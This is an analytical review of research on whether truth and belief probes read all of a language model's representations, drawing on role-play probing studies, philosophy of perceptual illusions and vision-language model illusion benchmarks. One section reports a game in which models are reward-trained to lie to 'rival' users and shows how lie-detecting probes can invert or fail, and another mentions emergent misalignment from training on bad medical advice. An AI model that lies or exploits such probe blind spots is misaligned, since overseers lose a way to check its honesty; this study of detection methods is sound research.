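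In these tests, the models may have had no beliefs for the probes to find. Someone who reads a long sum without checking it may form no view about whether it is right, and a model may do the same unless a prompt gives it a reason to check. A poor probe and a model with no view can produce the same uninformative reading, which makes it hard to tell whether probes miss any beliefs.

### Playing a role

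A language model playing Aristotle will deny that the Earth goes round the Sun. If a truth probe only tracked what the model was prepared to say, it would add nothing to the model's words. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with 15 characters, ten historical figures and five general types from particular periods. For each character, they wrote two sets of false statements on similar topics, one that the character would have accepted and one that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. Because all the statements are false, a difference in the probe's scores between the two sets would have to come from something other than their truth.

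The truth probes were trained on Marks and Tegmark's plain factual statements. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each character. The trained models stayed in character 98 percent of the time when asked who they were, but the scores for the characters' false beliefs rose by only 0.05.

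A behavioural test gave a similar result. The researchers had the model assert one of the character's false beliefs, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by these false claims only 14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for true claims that the character also accepted. It often backed down while still speaking as the character.

Two other kinds of training had deeper effects. Open Character Training trains a model to answer in line with a written description of a character's voice and outlook, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. The other kind trains a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, in this case bad medical advice, which makes it behave badly across many subjects. This side effect is called emergent misalignment.

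| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Stood by false claim | Reasoned from false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because its rise of 0.28 is for different false claims, which deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them. Even so, the probe scores clearly don't change in proportion to the behaviour. Open Character Training made the model about as stubborn as emergent misalignment did, but raised the truth score less than half as much.

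Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the statements a character would accept from those it would reject. The cosine between this endorsement direction and the truth direction was −0.003, which means they were almost at right angles. The truth probe was therefore not just detecting what the character would say. Role-play still had some effect on the truth probe, since under every method its scores for the characters' false beliefs rose relative to its scores for other false statements.

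The truth score also helped predict which individual claims a model would defend. Models defended about 7 percent of claims one standard deviation below the average score and 27 percent of claims one standard deviation above it. The correlation was weak (0.21), but the probe was not trained on whether a model would stand by a claim. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might track how plausible or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. They also found that when the same statements appeared in a chat, the performance of probes trained on plain text depended on the layer. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

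### A probe that reads the answer backwards

Researchers would like to use truth probes to catch models that lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which a probe works well while a model is honest and drops below chance when it starts lying, even though the model still represents the truth and has not learned to hide it.

The prompt tells the model that a flag is set to 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and tell rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter whose meaning changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter comes next. There are four kinds of trial:

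| User | Flag | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical on ally trials, so a researcher who trains a probe only on those trials can't tell from the labels whether it is reading the true value or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". On rival trials the two columns are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the true value has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

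Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for lying to rivals until it lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the true value could still be read from them. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. It also needed labelled examples of the model lying, which nobody has for a model that hasn't yet been caught lying.

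The probes trained on ally trials did not reverse for two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the flag was. These probes still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. When labels fit two interpretations, they don't determine which one a given probe will track.

The usual checks may not expose the difference. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions about how to treat rivals and compared two probes under one of those instructions. One probe had been trained under that instruction and the other under a standard one. Both classified every new ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

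Because the prompt states the flag's value, an accurate probe may just be reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore built a harder version in which the model has to work out the value, for example by comparing the number of items in two queues. On a Gemma model with instructions to lie, a probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it was reading the result of a computation. In the original game, the value was readable by layer 4. However, none of the models Jayabahu tested lied reliably in the harder version. Directions from the original game also failed to meet the uniformity requirement when applied to the harder version, with AUROC as low as 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma, even though the two tasks are very similar.

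The accurate direction also had little effect on behaviour. On the reward-trained Gemma, pushing activations along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths Jayabahu tried. On a model instructed to lie, pushing along it moved the share of truthful answers only between 37 and 52 percent on rival trials where the flag was 1. Pushing along the direction from the ally-only probe, which read the truth less accurately, moved that share between 16 and 93 percent. Since Jayabahu applied the same push on every trial, even this larger effect could be a general bias towards answering "1". The results show that the truth could be read from the model's activations, but not whether the model used or believed it.

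### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a probe could meet all four standards and still read something other than belief. Their main alternative is acceptance, a term they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. For example, a defence lawyer who privately believes her client is guilty may still accept throughout the trial that he is innocent. She plans on that basis, keeps her arguments consistent with it, and draws conclusions from it.

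Acceptances guide behaviour, can cover any subject, and have to be reasonably coherent. On ordinary facts they would usually be accurate too, since people mostly accept what they believe. The two differ when circumstances change, because beliefs respond to evidence and should stay the same across contexts, while acceptances depend on what is at stake. For example, the lawyer would stop treating her client as innocent if he asked to look after her house. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to detect such differences, and that designing a suitable dataset would itself be a research project. They raise the same worry about fragmented beliefs, where a system believes different things in different contexts.

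Friedman and Duede's remedy is to start with behaviour. Their example from neuroscience is weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Researchers had been studying the fish's responses to whole-body signals. Only after watching the fish catch prey did they learn that prey produce narrow signals, and applying such signals revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training and standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools, and how much of the conversation the model can see. They don't reject studying a model's internals, but they think it can't provide most of the explanation.

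The best reply is that a researcher can probe the same statement in many contexts, varying the evidence, the role and the stakes. A reading of belief should change with the evidence but not with the stakes. The role-play experiments come closest to this test. A model speaking as Darwin treats Darwin's views as settled for the conversation, which is much like acceptance. Its truth readings hardly changed, and a different direction represented what the character would endorse. Someone who saw only the model's in-character answers could easily have concluded that it believed them.

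This answers only part of the objection. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't vary the practical stakes, and relied on behavioural challenges to support their interpretation of the probes. They conclude that probes and behaviour can each mislead when used alone. That fits Friedman and Duede's milder claim that behaviour has to be part of the evidence, but it is no reason to give behaviour priority over probes.

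Stakes are also difficult to vary for a language model. We can find out what a person believes by offering her a dollar if she is right, because we know she wants the dollar. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Unless we have some idea of what a system wants, its behaviour is compatible with many different sets of beliefs, so they look inside the model instead.

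Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the other side in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They had AI agents predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript. This supports a behavioural approach when the aim is to predict behaviour. It has less bearing on whether a truth probe reads belief, since a probe could read a real belief without adding to what the transcript already reveals.

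### Do belief probes read every belief?

Completeness for beliefs covers every statement a probe might be given, but researchers can directly check a probe's accuracy only on facts they know and have good reason to think the model represents correctly. For a contested theory, a forecast or a conclusion the model reached but did not state, they have to assume that the probe works as it did on statements about cities and arithmetic. This assumption is called uniformity, and it has failed for some probes between plain and negated sentences, between plain text and chats, and between two versions of the same game.

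None of these experiments found a belief that no probe could read. Negated facts became readable in deeper layers, and the flag became readable with a better training set. But researchers could recognise and fix those failures because they already knew the right answers. A single linear probe at a single layer very probably doesn't capture every belief. Some better collection of probes might, but nobody yet has a way to confirm this for statements whose answers we don't already know.

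## The argument from illusions that survive correction

Researchers fixed several of the failures described so far by probing deeper layers or using better training sets. The Müller-Lyer illusion raises a different problem, which would remain even if a belief probe read every judgement correctly.

The German psychologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published the figure in 1889. The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed that the line with the reversed arrowheads looks longer because the visual system applies rules for scaling size with distance that don't suit a flat drawing. Whatever the cause, measuring the lines doesn't make them look equal.

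Other illusions persist in the same way. Quilty-Dunn, in *Believing in Perceiving*, uses a photograph of an Ames room, which is built so that a woman on the right looks nearly twice as tall as a man on the left, who is actually farther away. Viewers who learn this stop believing that she is a giant, but she still looks like one to them.

### The argument and its premises

The argument against the completeness of belief probes has six steps:

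1. The lower line looks longer to the viewer.
2. She judges that the lines are equal, and she doesn't also judge that the lower one is longer.
3. So the appearance is not one of her judgements.
4. The appearance is a representation, since it presents the lines as being a certain way and can be wrong about them.
5. A perfect reading of her judgements reports her judgements and nothing else.
6. So a perfect reading of her judgements leaves out one of her representations.

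Hardly anybody denies that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to a viewer who is sure they are equal. The philosopher Gareth Evans called this a well-known fact in 1982. The disputed premises are that the viewer has only one belief about the lines and that the appearance is a representation. Belief theories of perception deny the first.

Naïve realists can resist the idea that the appearance is a representation. They hold that the objects we perceive are themselves part of our experience, so they don't have to treat an illusion as an inner state with false content. Phillips (2016), in *Naïve Realism and the Science of (Some) Illusions*, argues that a simple, empirically grounded model of illusion fits this view better than critics of naïve realism suppose. But naïve realism is a theory of conscious experience, so a visual system could still contain states that carry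 information about length and guide what the system does. Those are the states in question for a neural network, and whether they are representations depends on the information and use conditions.

A more practical reply is to probe the viewer's belief about the appearance, using the statement "the lower line looks longer to me". This works for people, who can notice how things look to them. But Byrne (2021) points out in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception* that many animals perceive things without ever knowing that they do. Things would still appear a certain way to these animals, but they would have no beliefs about those appearances for a probe to find.

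A network can also have a belief about an appearance without having the appearance itself. A language model that has read about the Müller-Lyer figure might represent it as true that the lower line looks longer, even if it has never processed an image. A belief about an appearance is useful evidence of that appearance, but either can exist without the other.

### Belief-independence and modularity

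An appearance that stays the same whatever the viewer believes is called belief-independent. To explain why some appearances are like this, the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that perception starts in modules, special-purpose mechanisms that process what the senses deliver without access to most of what the person knows. If a module works out the lengths of the lines, it never receives the result of measuring them. Zenon Pylyshyn defended a related claim in 1999, that beliefs affect where people direct their attention before early visual processing and what they conclude after it, but not the processing itself.

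Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed the evidence in 2016 and were sceptical of most reported effects of belief on perception. Some who replied to them thought that shifts of attention should count as such effects, so part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Perceptual Experience*, Hill (2022) accepts that thoughts can influence perception, for example by directing attention to whatever matters for the current task, but doubts that this influence is pervasive.

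The illusion alone can't settle this dispute. Learning the truth does not make it go away, but Edward (2011), in *Theory-Laden Experience and Illusions*, objects that the new belief could still affect the experience in other ways. Years of experience might also change how the illusion looks in a way that one measurement can't. McCauley and Henrich (2006) discuss this slower change in *Susceptibility to the Muller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*. The illusion is also often cited as an example of culture's power over perception, and Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, examine that claim.

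The argument about probes requires only that the lines sometimes still look unequal after the viewer has corrected her judgement, so it doesn't depend on who is right. Attention, practice or upbringing could all weaken the illusion without removing those cases.

### Perception as an inclination to believe

David Armstrong (1968) and George Pitcher (1971) tried to explain perception in terms of belief to avoid sense-data, the private mental objects that some philosophers thought we perceive directly. Sanhueza Rodríguez (2020), in *The Ontological Importance of Being a Perceptual Attitude*, quotes Armstrong's claim that perception is "nothing but the acquiring of true or false beliefs" about one's body and surroundings. On this view, someone who sees the Müller-Lyer figure for the first time just acquires a false belief that the lines on the page differ in length, rather than perceiving a private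 pair of unequal lines.

Evans objected that this makes perception too intellectual. Belief, as he used the word, is tied to judgement and reasons, while perception is a more primitive process that newborn babies and bats also have. Sanhueza Rodríguez replies that Armstrong had a much less demanding notion of belief. For example, Armstrong would credit a baby with colour concepts if it responded systematically to blocks of different colours. In Sanhueza Rodríguez's reading, the comparison was mainly meant to show that perception, like belief, can be wrong.

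Armstrong said that a viewer who has measured the lines still gets a belief from her senses, but that stronger beliefs hold it "in check". Goldstick thinks he put this badly, because a belief that somebody doesn't come to hold isn't their belief at all (*In Defence of David Armstrong's Materialist Theory of Perception*, 2021). Goldstick speaks of an inclination to believe instead. Roughly, a mind acquires an inclination to believe something if it starts to believe it, or would do so if not for its other beliefs. The viewer is inclined to believe that the lower line is longer because she would believe it if she knew nothing to the contrary.

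Goldstick compares the persisting illusion to a desire that loses to a stronger one. Someone who stays late to finish a report may want to go home the whole time. He also uses inclinations to explain how seeing differs from imagining. When we picture two unequal lines, even in great detail, we only entertain the thought that they are there, whereas seeing or hallucinating them inclines us to believe it.

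This account of the appearance is plausible, but if it is right, belief probes are incomplete. If the viewer has only an inclination, a belief probe should return a number near 0 for "the lower line is longer". That number doesn't measure the inclination, so we would need another probe to read it.

Goldstick's definition is also too broad to test for appearances in a network. Suppose a network would judge the lower line longer from the picture alone, but judges the lines equal once it also receives their measurements. If we describe its judgements as beliefs, the network meets the definition, because only the measurements stop it from believing that the lines are unequal. Yet the measurements might have removed every trace of the inequality from its activations. What the network would have believed without the measurements therefore doesn't establish that it has an appearance now.

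### Perception as a belief that the viewer doesn't endorse

Byrne and Quilty-Dunn defend the bolder view that a viewer who has measured the lines believes both that they are equal and that they are unequal. Byrne observes that Evans's point about the illusion isn't enough to show that someone can perceive something without believing it. We also have to assume that someone who believes the lines are equal doesn't also believe they are unequal, and people do sometimes have contradictory beliefs.

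Byrne's positive case starts with simpler animals, which never resist what they perceive and so had no need to evolve a separate step of accepting it. For them, perceiving something is already believing it. Evolution works by small changes, so humans have probably kept this arrangement and added an ability to inhibit some of the resulting beliefs. Byrne compares an inhibited perceptual belief to a delusion, which can survive strong contrary evidence and have little effect on the rest of a person's reasoning. Even if beliefs ought to change when the evidence does, it doesn't follow that they always do. Byrne admits that the argument is "hardly decisive".

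Quilty-Dunn gives a fuller account of how the two beliefs could coexist. In his example, Leah is looking at a green square and thinking that Tom Hanks is overrated. She can stop thinking about Tom Hanks whenever she likes, but while she attends to the square she can't stop believing that it is there. Her senses produce this belief automatically. Quilty-Dunn argues that a mind works better this way than if it had to compare everything it perceived with everything it already believed, which would take far too long if it saw a tiger. If Leah decides that she is hallucinating, her senses still work as before, and the process that turns their output into belief doesn't draw on her other beliefs, so we should expect the perceptual belief to persist.

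She keeps the belief but no longer endorses it. To endorse a belief, for Quilty-Dunn, is to attribute it to oneself and be willing to assert and defend it. People can have beliefs that they don't endorse. For example, someone might edge away from another passenger on the subway and be dismayed to notice a racist belief in herself. If Leah endorses only the belief that there is no square, this explains why she answers "no" when asked whether there is one.

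The obvious objection is that a state with so little influence on what Leah says and does isn't a belief. Quilty-Dunn replies that beliefs are defined by what they tend to cause, and that other states can block those effects. Someone may want a beer and believe there is one in the fridge, yet stay at the desk to finish a paper. They still have the belief, because it would have led them to the fridge if they hadn't had the paper to finish. Likewise, if Leah had never measured the lines, her perceptual state would have led her to say that the lower one was longer.

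The state may also have more influence than it seems to. A tiger in a realistic virtual-reality game can frighten players who know it isn't there. In experiments that Daniel Gilbert and colleagues published in 1993, people whose attention was overloaded drew inferences from written statements even after learning that the statements were false. Quilty-Dunn says nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with perceptual illusions.

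In another test he proposes, people look at a figure in which they see a triangle that isn't there, and researchers time how long they take to reject the sentence "There is a triangle in front of me." If they are slower than people who don't see the illusion, they may be overcoming a persistent false belief. But this result would not tell us much about whether appearances are beliefs, because an appearance that was not a belief could also compete with the judgement and slow people down.

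Many philosophers say instead that the viewer has a perceptual "seeming", a separate kind of attitude that presents something as true without being a belief. Quilty-Dunn suggests a difference that experiments could in principle detect. If seeing an apple gives somebody a belief, that belief can combine directly with a desire for an apple and make them reach for it, whereas a seeming would have to produce a belief first. Jack Lyons takes a position between the two, holding that the same perceptual state is a belief in ordinary cases but stops being one when the viewer knows about the illusion.

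The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "belief". Mendelovici, in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, defines a belief as a cognitive state that takes some proposition to be true, and counts perceptual states as sensory rather than cognitive. On her definition, the appearance can't be a belief, however much it behaves like one. Helton and Nanay (2023), in *Against the Very Idea of a Perceptual Belief*, question the category of perceptual belief, which Quilty-Dunn relies on. They consider whether perceptual beliefs differ from other beliefs in content, justification or origin, and find problems with each way of drawing the distinction.

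If Byrne and Quilty-Dunn are right that the appearance is a belief, a probe that is complete for beliefs should return a number near 1 for both "the two lines are equal in length" and "the lower line is longer". A probe that returned a number near 0 for the second statement would have missed a belief, so the illusion would count against its completeness for beliefs as well as for representations in general.

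A probe that did return two high numbers would violate the coherence standard from Herrmann and Levinstein, so researchers might reject it even though it had reported both beliefs correctly. The numbers also wouldn't show which belief the viewer endorses, which we need to know to predict what she will say. If the appearance counts as a belief, a belief probe should detect it, but one number per statement still can't distinguish the appearance from the judgement.

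### How much of an appearance fits into a statement

Most appearances have much more content than a short sentence, though the discussion so far has ignored this. Hill uses a low estimate that adults can tell about a million colours apart, but the typical English speaker knows only 20,000 to 35,000 words, and a small fraction of those are for colours. We can point to a colour and call it "that shade", but the phrase identifies the shade only for someone already perceiving it. Shapes raise the same difficulty. A hiker can take in the jagged outline of a mountain range at a glance, but to describe it exactly she would have to photograph it, lay a fine grid over the picture and work out an equation for the outline.

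Hill also argues that perception lacks most of the logical structure of sentences. The viewer can judge that a liquid is not green without having any idea what colour it is, but if she sees that it isn't green, it must look blue, colourless, or some other way that rules out green. Nothing can look merely "not green" or merely "either red or green". This suggests that the Müller-Lyer lines can't look unequal without one looking longer, whereas someone who has only heard that they are unequal may have no view about which is longer.

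Hill concludes that perception doesn't consist of concepts, while Byrne thinks that all perception, even in bees, involves concepts because it involves belief. Probes face much the same practical difficulty either way. Two lines are simple enough that we could probe a series of statements, such as "the lower line is 10 percent longer" and "the lower line is 20 percent longer", and get a fair idea of how they look, though a probe that returns a length would be better. No manageable list of statements would give us a fair idea of how the mountain range looks.

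### Chalmers's broader class of attitudes

Chalmers avoids some of these difficulties by widening the class of attitudes instead of the class of beliefs. On his account, a bee that senses its environment endorses a structure, which need not resemble a sentence. The structure could be a spatial layout or a set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be if the bee's senses were right. Such a state can be true or false, so it can misrepresent the world as a sentence can.

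The Müller-Lyer appearance fits this description well. Its content would be a layout in which the lower line is longer than the upper one. This account doesn't require the viewer to hold contradictory beliefs, and it also works for seeing mountain ranges and for animals without language.

However, the viewer who has measured the lines doesn't endorse the unequal layout in Quilty-Dunn's sense, since she won't assert or defend it. Chalmers presumably means something weaker by "endorsing", so that her visual system can endorse a layout that she rejects. A complete record of her attitudes would then need separate, labelled entries for the appearance and the judgement.

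Chalmers's broader class therefore supports the argument's conclusion, but it risks making completeness for attitudes true by definition. If every representation counts as an attitude, a record of all attitudes is a record of all representations. We would still have to find methods that could produce that record.

### A network with two directions

We can see how a probe might confuse an appearance with a judgement in a made-up network whose activations have only two parts. Let

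$$h = a\,u + b\,v$$

where u and v are directions at right angles to each other, each of length 1. The number a is 1 if the lower line looks longer to the network and 0 if it doesn't. The number b is 1 if the network judges that the lower line is longer and 0 if it doesn't. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a probe returns w · h without the sigmoid function, and that we read anything above 0.5 as "yes".

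In ordinary images, lines look longer when they are longer, so a and b are equal. A researcher trains a probe on such images and happens to get w = 0.8u + 0.2v. The table compares it with two others:

| Image | a | b | w = 0.8u + 0.2v | w = v | w = u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower line is longer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary equal lines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Müller-Lyer figure, after correction | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

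All three probes are perfect on ordinary images, so those images can't distinguish them. On the Müller-Lyer figure, the researcher's probe returns 0.8, indicating a judgement the network hasn't made. The probe w = v correctly returns 0 but gives no sign that the lower line looks longer. Any probe of the form w = cu + (1 − c)v is perfect on ordinary images and returns c on the illusion, so ordinary images provide no basis for choosing c.

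Different training methods will pick different values. Take the difference-of-means method from Marks and Tegmark, and suppose that half of the training images show a longer lower line. The average activation is u + v for those images and 0 for the others, so the direction is θ = u + v. The overall average is 0.5u + 0.5v. Once we subtract it, the activation for the illusion becomes 0.5u − 0.5v, and

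$$\theta \cdot (0.5u - 0.5v) = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$$

With the sigmoid function restored, the probe returns exactly 0.5. A researcher would probably conclude that the network was unsure about the lines, but it represents a definite appearance and a definite judgement that disagree with each other.

The result also depends on how strongly the network encodes each of them, because the probe's output follows the stronger signal, whether or not that is the one the researcher wanted to measure. If the appearance is twice as large, so that h = 2au + bv, the same method gives θ = 2u + v. The total for the illusion is then 1.5 instead of 0, and the probe returns about 0.82.

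Adding known illusions to the training images solves the problem in this simple network, where h = au + bv. One such illusion is the corrected Müller-Lyer figure. If the researcher labels it 0 because the network judges the lines equal, the only direction that fits all the labels exactly is w = v. If she labels it 1 because the lower line looks longer, the only one is w = u. The illusion shows that a reading of beliefs is incomplete, but the researcher can read the appearance as easily as the judgement if she trains a separate probe for it.

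Activations in a real network are noisy and contain thousands of numbers, so a researcher would need many illusions and an independent reason to trust the labels. She would also have to check that the network uses the appearance. If she pushes the activation along u and the network changes its answer to "Which line looks longer?", the network is using the appearance. If the push never changes anything, a may be left over from earlier processing. The activation would still carry information about how the lines look, but that information would fail the use condition, and the argument would lose its premise that the appearance is a representation.

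None of this shows that any actual network has two such states. Suppose researchers show a network the Müller-Lyer figure and give it the correct measurements. It may ignore them and still judge the lower line longer, so that a and b are both 1. It may revise everything, so that both are 0. Or it may do what people do and keep a at 1 while b falls to 0. A belief probe would miss an appearance only in this last kind of network. The network's answer can't distinguish this case from complete revision, since in both cases the network would say that the lines are equal. Researchers have to look for the appearance in the activations after the network has given the right answer.

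## What vision-language models answer when shown illusions

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so researchers can show it the Müller-Lyer figure, tell it that the lines are equal, and ask which looks longer. If it accepts that they are equal but says that the lower one looks longer, it answers like people who still see the illusion after being told the lines are equal. Its activations may still represent the lower line as longer. But it may also have learned from its training data that people say this about the figure, since explanations of famous illusions are easy to find online.

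### Early evidence of recall

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) found strong signs of recall in models that newer ones have since replaced. He altered ten well-known illusions to remove the deception, for example by giving the Müller-Lyer lines very different lengths. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised the real illusions better than the other five models he tested, but they also reported most of the altered pictures as illusions. They called some plain control pictures illusions too, and made more errors when the question began with "In the following visual illusion". Ullman thought the models were probably matching each picture to similar ones from their training, rather than making the errors of human vision.

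A model can also do well on questions about illusions without seeing them. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4-Turbo multiple-choice questions without the images. It answered 88 percent of the questions about motion illusions correctly, where guessing would score 33 percent. It presumably relied on the expectation that a still picture is not really moving. Researchers use the term "language prior" for an expectation that comes from text and common knowledge rather than the image.

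### VI-Probe

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces VI-Probe, a set of images based on 27 classic illusions, to separate memory from perception. Each illusion has an original and an altered version. For example, the lines in the original Müller-Lyer figure are equal, while those in the altered one actually differ. Each version also has a control image without the inducers, the parts that cause the illusion, such as the arrowheads. The researchers asked models whether the lines were equal and, separately, whether they were different, and counted a model as correct only if it got both questions right.

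Their main measure, the illusion multiplier, compares how much accuracy changes with and without the inducers:

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{altered}}|}{|A_{\text{original control}} - A_{\text{altered control}}|}$$

Here A is accuracy, and the full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. These are the results for four of the 15 models:

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
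|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

GPT-5 noticed about half of the real differences without the inducers, but almost none with them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model's memory of the classic figures overrode the image. Claude Opus 4.1 has a value near 1, which they interpret as competition between memory and perception. A low value is harder to interpret. They attribute Qwen's low value to weak vision, but Claude Haiku 4.5 also has one, and it was the most accurate of the four models on both kinds of altered image.

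GPT-5 answered from memory even when it was shown the Müller-Lyer arrowheads without any lines to compare. It always said the lines were equal, as they are in the classic figure.

When GPT-5 was told to ignore prior knowledge and judge only by the image, its accuracy on altered size illusions rose from 2 to 66 percent, while its accuracy on the originals fell from 98 to 14 percent. Sun and colleagues describe this as a switch from recall to visual analysis. But accurate visual analysis should have helped with both, and under the same instruction GPT-5 still got every original control right. It misjudged equal lines and circles mainly when the inducers were present. They may have looked unequal to GPT-5 once it stopped relying on memory, or it may have treated the instruction as a hint that the familiar answer was wrong.

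### Watanabe's instruction ladder

VI-Probe's questions are about what is physically true, so a memorized answer about a classic figure is usually correct. To study appearances, researchers also have to ask how the figure looks. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) asked both kinds of question about 25 illusions of size, shape, brightness, colour, depth and motion.

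Watanabe drew new images so that the models could not recognise a picture from their training data. Each illusion has a normal version, a reversed version and a control. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, the arrowheads make the other line look longer, and the control has no arrowheads. Watanabe drew each version four times with different colours, sizes and positions, for a total of 300 images.

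The "ladder" is a set of eight prompts, or rungs. For a Müller-Lyer figure whose top line looks longer to people, they are:

| Rung | What the prompt adds | Question |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | The false claim that the bottom line is slightly longer | Which looks longer? |
| 0 | Nothing | Which looks longer? |
| 1 | A warning not to be fooled by appearances | Which looks longer? |
| 2 | Nothing | Which is actually longer? |
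| 3 | The fact that this is an illusion | Which looks longer? |
| 4 | The fact that it is an illusion of length | Which looks longer? |
| 5 | The illusion's name | Which looks longer? |
| 6 | The fact that the lines are equal | Which looks longer? |

The models could answer "top", "bottom" or "same". Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking off and with thinking on, which lets a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Every prompt had three wordings, and each model in each setting answered each wording 16 times per image, for a total of 460,800 answers.

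### How reversing the figure cancels a preference

A model that often says "top" may just prefer that word. The wording of rung 6, which states that the lines are equal and then asks "Even so, which line looks longer?", also encourages models to pick a line. Thirteen of the illusions, including the Müller-Lyer figure, ask for a choice between two sides, and for these Watanabe uses the measure

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{ill}}}{n_{\text{ill}} + n_{\text{other}}}$$

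Here n_ill is the number of answers that name the side the illusion favours, and n_other is the number that name the opposite side. Answers of "same" don't count. The totals combine the normal and reversed images.

Suppose a model names a side 100 times on normal images, where the illusion favours the top line, and 100 times on reversed images, where it favours the bottom one. If the model always says "top", its answer matches the illusion 100 times out of 200, so D is 0.5. If it always follows the arrowheads, D is 1. If it says "top" 90 times on the normal images and "bottom" 60 times on the reversed ones, n_ill is 90 + 60 = 150, and D is 0.75.

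More generally, let t_N and t_R be the shares of side answers that say "top" on normal and reversed images. If the model names a side equally often on both, then

$$D = \frac{t_N + (1 - t_R)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t_N - t_R}{2}$$

A preference for "top" that raises t_N and t_R by the same amount therefore doesn't change D. Neither does a memorised answer that ignores the arrowheads, such as "the top line looks longer". These effects cancel less exactly if the model names a side more often on one version than the other. A model that named a side on 100 normal images and only 50 reversed ones, and answered "top" each time, would have a D of 0.67.

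### What the models answered

The models almost always gave the physically correct answer when Watanabe asked for it. When he asked how the figures looked, they mostly gave the illusion answer, even after he had told them the truth:

| Model and setting | Illusion answers about physical fact (rung 2) | Illusion answers about looks, after the truth (rung 6) | Illusions with a stimulus-driven effect (rung 6) |
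|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 16 of 25 |

Naming the illusion or its kind did not reduce the illusion answers either. Among the prompts that asked how things looked, only the warning reduced them, especially with thinking on.

With thinking on, when Sonnet named a side at rung 6, it chose the one the illusion favours 85 percent of the time on average (D = 0.85, 95 percent interval 0.74 to 0.96). Haiku's D was 0.77 with thinking on and 0.55 with it off, so without thinking, its many illusion answers hardly followed the inducers.

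Sonnet's D averaged 0.85 but varied widely between illusions. It was 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer figure and several others. For the Ponzo figure, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer, it was 0.46, no better than a fixed preference. People see the Ponzo illusion, and it is famous enough that Sonnet has very probably read about it, so either human-like perception or knowledge of people's reports should have led Sonnet to answer as people do. The score may be low because Watanabe's drawings of the figure produce only a weak effect, but he did not test them on people.

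Watanabe also checked whether the models could see real differences. Some control images contained a 10 percent difference, for example in length or brightness. Sonnet and Haiku with thinking on picked the larger or lighter side in 99 or 100 percent of cases. Haiku with thinking off did so in 77 percent. Watanabe takes this as evidence that the models could also compare the lines and discs in the illusions.

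However, real differences appeared only in the images without inducers. In the illusions, the items being compared always matched, so a model could have answered the physical question by recognising the figure and recalling that the lines are equal. To rule this out, a researcher would have to add real differences to the illusions, as Sun and colleagues did, and see whether Sonnet and Haiku avoid GPT-5's mistake.

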